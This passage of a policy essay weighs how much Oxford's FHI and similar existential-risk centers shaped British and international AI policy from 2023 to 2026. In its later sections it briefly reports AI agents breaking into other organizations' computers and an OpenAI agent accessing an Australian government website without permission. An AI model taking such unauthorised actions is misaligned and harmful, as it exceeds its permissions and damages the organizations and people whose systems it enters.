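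However, a policy window is of little use to a center that can't act. FHI had studied catastrophes for 15 years when COVID-19 arrived, and its biosecurity researchers recognized the danger early. A forecasting project by FHI researchers produced analysis for officials in several countries and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to forecast the pandemic further ahead for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, but the expansion never happened. Ough reports that a donor offered the money, but that Oxford's bureaucracy made it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

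A center can always defend a lack of policy change by saying that the window for it has not opened yet. But at least two windows have opened since the centers began, so we can check what changed. After COVID-19, Britain made modest changes to how it assesses risk. After ChatGPT's release, it created a well-funded institute to test AI but passed no law to regulate the companies that develop it.

The missing law is especially telling because the Labour Party had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, and then won the election. More than two years later, 10 Downing Street's announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* included a promise to pass a cybersecurity bill but did not mention one on advanced AI. Attention had produced a commitment, but it had still not become law after a change of prime minister.

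Preparation also matters more than alarm when a policy window opens. If the AI Security Institute is the best result of the window that ChatGPT opened, much of the credit should go to people who had already worked out how to test AI systems, whether or not they had warned politicians about extinction.

### What ChatGPT, scientists and companies did

Most people did not learn about the risks of AI from a research center. In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that an early OpenAI model had meant nothing to the public but that ChatGPT "became a household name" overnight. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

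Well-known scientists and company leaders added their authority to warnings about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament. None of the three centers organized the statement.

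LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that MPs questioned Burnham about AI in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. FHI's Toby Ord had given a similar figure in *The Precipice*, about one in ten, but over a century. Hubinger's estimate was more alarming and he worked for a company building the systems, which helps explain why politicians reacted to him.

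Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the warnings from Anthropic's researchers by calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. Five years earlier, in *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues had asked Britain to build support for a treaty on risks to humanity's future. The idea of a treaty was back in British politics, but employees of an AI company had prompted its return.

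The centers' defenders can reasonably reply that ChatGPT got politicians talking about AI, but doesn't explain why so many of them talked about extinction rather than only about jobs, copyright and students cheating on essays. Someone had to supply the idea that AI might endanger the whole species, and the centers had been developing it for years.

They had also reached several of the people who later raised the alarm. Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, soon after he co-founded DeepMind. Stuart Russell gave the main address at another conference in Oxford in 2013. Before Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI, he wrote that *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Altman's remark is the strongest of this evidence because he named the book. Speaking at a conference doesn't show that a person learned anything there, and Hassabis may have come because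 he was already worried.

There is also some evidence that politicians were listening to existential-risk researchers before ChatGPT. In September 2021, 14 months before its release, Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. But the speech was mainly about climate change, which already had politicians' attention without FHI's help.

Comparing risks gives a rough test of these explanations. The centers have studied AI, pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes, among other dangers. Interest in pandemics rose after COVID-19 and interest in AI rose after ChatGPT, but no event did the same for supervolcanoes, and they have remained a specialist subject. If research and advocacy were enough to raise a risk's profile, supervolcanoes should have gained more attention. It looks as though events mostly determine which danger politicians notice and when. The centers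 had more influence over how politicians understood the danger once they had noticed it.

The centers' contribution was still substantial. Parliaments might not have discussed extinction without both a powerful product and an existing body of ideas. But FHI, CSER and FLI were not the only sources of those ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. He and others would probably have kept people discussing the subject without the centers, though perhaps with less academic respectability.

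### Did the attention come at someone else's expense?

Some critics think the attention was not an achievement. Officials can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so discussing machines that might escape human control leaves less time for biased hiring software or the working conditions of people who label data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential ideas about AI governance can create a "visibility gap" around social, political, economic and environmental harms that researchers have already documented.

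This charge holds only if talk of existential risk causes the neglect of current harms, rather than merely coinciding with it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds this link weak. For example, technology executives are prominent in debates about AI, and some oppose regulation, but they might be just as prominent if nobody had mentioned extinction. Companies also worry publicly about immediate harms, because those can damage their brands. The paper concedes that abstract talk about AI systems that don't exist could distract people, especially if the speaker dismisses current harms.

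In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a test of the distraction claim, based on three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants also worried more about present harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people can only worry so much, so worrying about extinction makes them worry less about present harms.

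The survey experiments are weaker evidence about governments, because a minister with room for only one bill has to choose between issues, while a person can worry about two at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading a few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage.

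Critics could find better support in what the British government said when it renamed its AI institute in February 2025. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI "could undermine human control," but would not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination." So the institute kept one of the centers' main concerns and excluded one of their critics'.

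But there is no sign that the centers asked for this. Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and in the same speech he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists." Britain also has separate regulators for discrimination and data protection. To show that existential risk had displaced bias, a critic would need to find money or staff that moved from work on bias to work on existential risk.

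The complaint about funders is harder to dismiss. A few foundations and wealthy donors have paid for much of this field. GovAI's supporters in 2025 included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, had been FHI's largest funder, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had paid for Hilton's paper on Britain's risk assessment. GovAI admitted in its 2024 report that it relied on a "relatively small number of donors" and wanted more. Voters did not choose these donors' priorities, though the priorities may be right. Someone who thinks governments should hear mainly about problems people already face can reasonably object to the agenda, even if it distracted nobody from those problems.

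The dispute became less clear in late 2026, when some of the predicted dangers began causing everyday problems. In November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attack was AI-assisted, although investigations were continuing. Part of the additional £500 million that the government committed in its Budget to testing advanced AI, using AI for cyber defense, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils addresses the concerns of both sides.

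An attack on a benefits system gives governments a reason to spend more on security, but it does not bring humanity closer to extinction. Governments might have spent more even if nobody had written about existential risk.

### From the 2023 peak to the 2025 reversals

Official interest in the dangers of advanced AI first peaked in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit.

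Much of this was gone within 15 months. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February France hosted the next major summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety." Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, and Kyle renamed the British institute the same week.

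No center caused these reversals, and none could have done much to stop them. Nobody had shown in the meantime that advanced AI was safe. The causes belong to Kingdon's politics stream. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and European governments wanted economic growth and did not want to fall behind the United States and China.

Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, complaining that it did too little on national security. Kyle's speech shows that the government was still interested in the dangers of AI, but it had stopped using the word "safety," which had become unpopular in Washington.

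The British institute survived. It had £360 million of government money, according to a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had created similar bodies. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public that April because of its hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government organization outside the United States that got to test it.

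Biden's order and Sunak's institute came from the same burst of attention, but only the institute outlasted a change of government. A new president can revoke an order with one signature, while a new government has reasons to keep an institute that has staff, a budget and useful results.

The British institute has its own weakness, however, because no law entitles it to test a company's models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The institute confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By mid-October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only after weeks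 of talks with the American government and the companies. The binding law that Labour had promised could have required companies to give the institute access, though it would still be difficult to enforce against foreign companies.

### The return of attention in 2026

While national governments were losing interest, California and New York passed binding laws on advanced AI in 2025, though FLI played at most an indirect role. The White House returned to the subject in September 2026, when Trump and six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The agreement is not legally binding.

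President Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's AI order, gave his own agreement the official name White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Bostrom's bestseller had made the word "superintelligence" familiar, and its use in the title of a presidential agreement would have seemed very unlikely when FHI was founded. But AI companies had since adopted superintelligence as a goal, so Trump's staff probably heard the word from them. The more immediate cause of the accord was a summer in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers.

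Burnham's change of mind is easier to trace. When he became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* In September he gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. By the end of November he had made himself chair of a new Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact," when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He called the speed of AI's rise in importance "unbelievable."

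Burnham had plenty of reasons to highlight the risks of frontier AI by the time of his speech. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) lists a series of technology outages in the preceding weeks, a warning from the Bank of England and another from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on essential infrastructure within two years. Tom Ough, who wrote the history of FHI, commented that it had taken the attack on the pensions department and the letter from the AI Security Institute to get Burnham "truly exercised." Although Ough knows FHI's work well, he did not mention it as a cause.

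Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026) reports that Australia's government also moved that month to create an AI regulator. Companies will probably have to report risks, and outside experts will evaluate the most advanced models. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI agent accessed information on an Australian government website without permission, which may have helped persuade ministers.

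| Event | Nearer cause | Evidence of a center's part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and British AI institute, 2023 | ChatGPT, followed by warnings from scientists and companies | FLI's pause letter; people from the centers' network who joined the institute |
| Biden's order revoked, January 2025 | A new president | None |
| Paris summit and the renamed institute, February 2025 | Governments' desire for growth and good relations with Washington | None |
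| California and New York laws, 2025 | State legislators and the groups that sponsored the bills | Possible help from FLI through an ally |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Incidents involving companies' AI agents | None found |
| Australian regulator, November 2026 | Unclear, possibly an incident | None found |
| Burnham's Cabinet committee, November 2026 | A cyberattack and the AI institute's letter | Indirect, through people at the institute |

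No center was clearly the nearer cause in any of these cases, which limits what the centers can claim. They may still have had an effect, since ideas that took 20 years to spread will rarely be the last thing to happen before a decision. But they could not keep AI on the agenda in 2025, and it returned only because computers were hacked.

The letter to Burnham also makes attention and policy harder to separate, because here a policy produced attention. In 2023 a wave of attention led Sunak to create an institute. Three years later, after much of that attention had faded, the institute's staff persuaded another prime minister that the danger was urgent. They were probably more effective at this than any university center, because a prime minister can hardly ignore a warning from his own officials.

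Whether the new attention lasts longer depends on what Burnham does with it. The extra £500 million is in the Budget, but the Manchester Compact is still only a commitment. The G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. His Cabinet committee could end before then, since any later prime minister can abolish it without asking Parliament.
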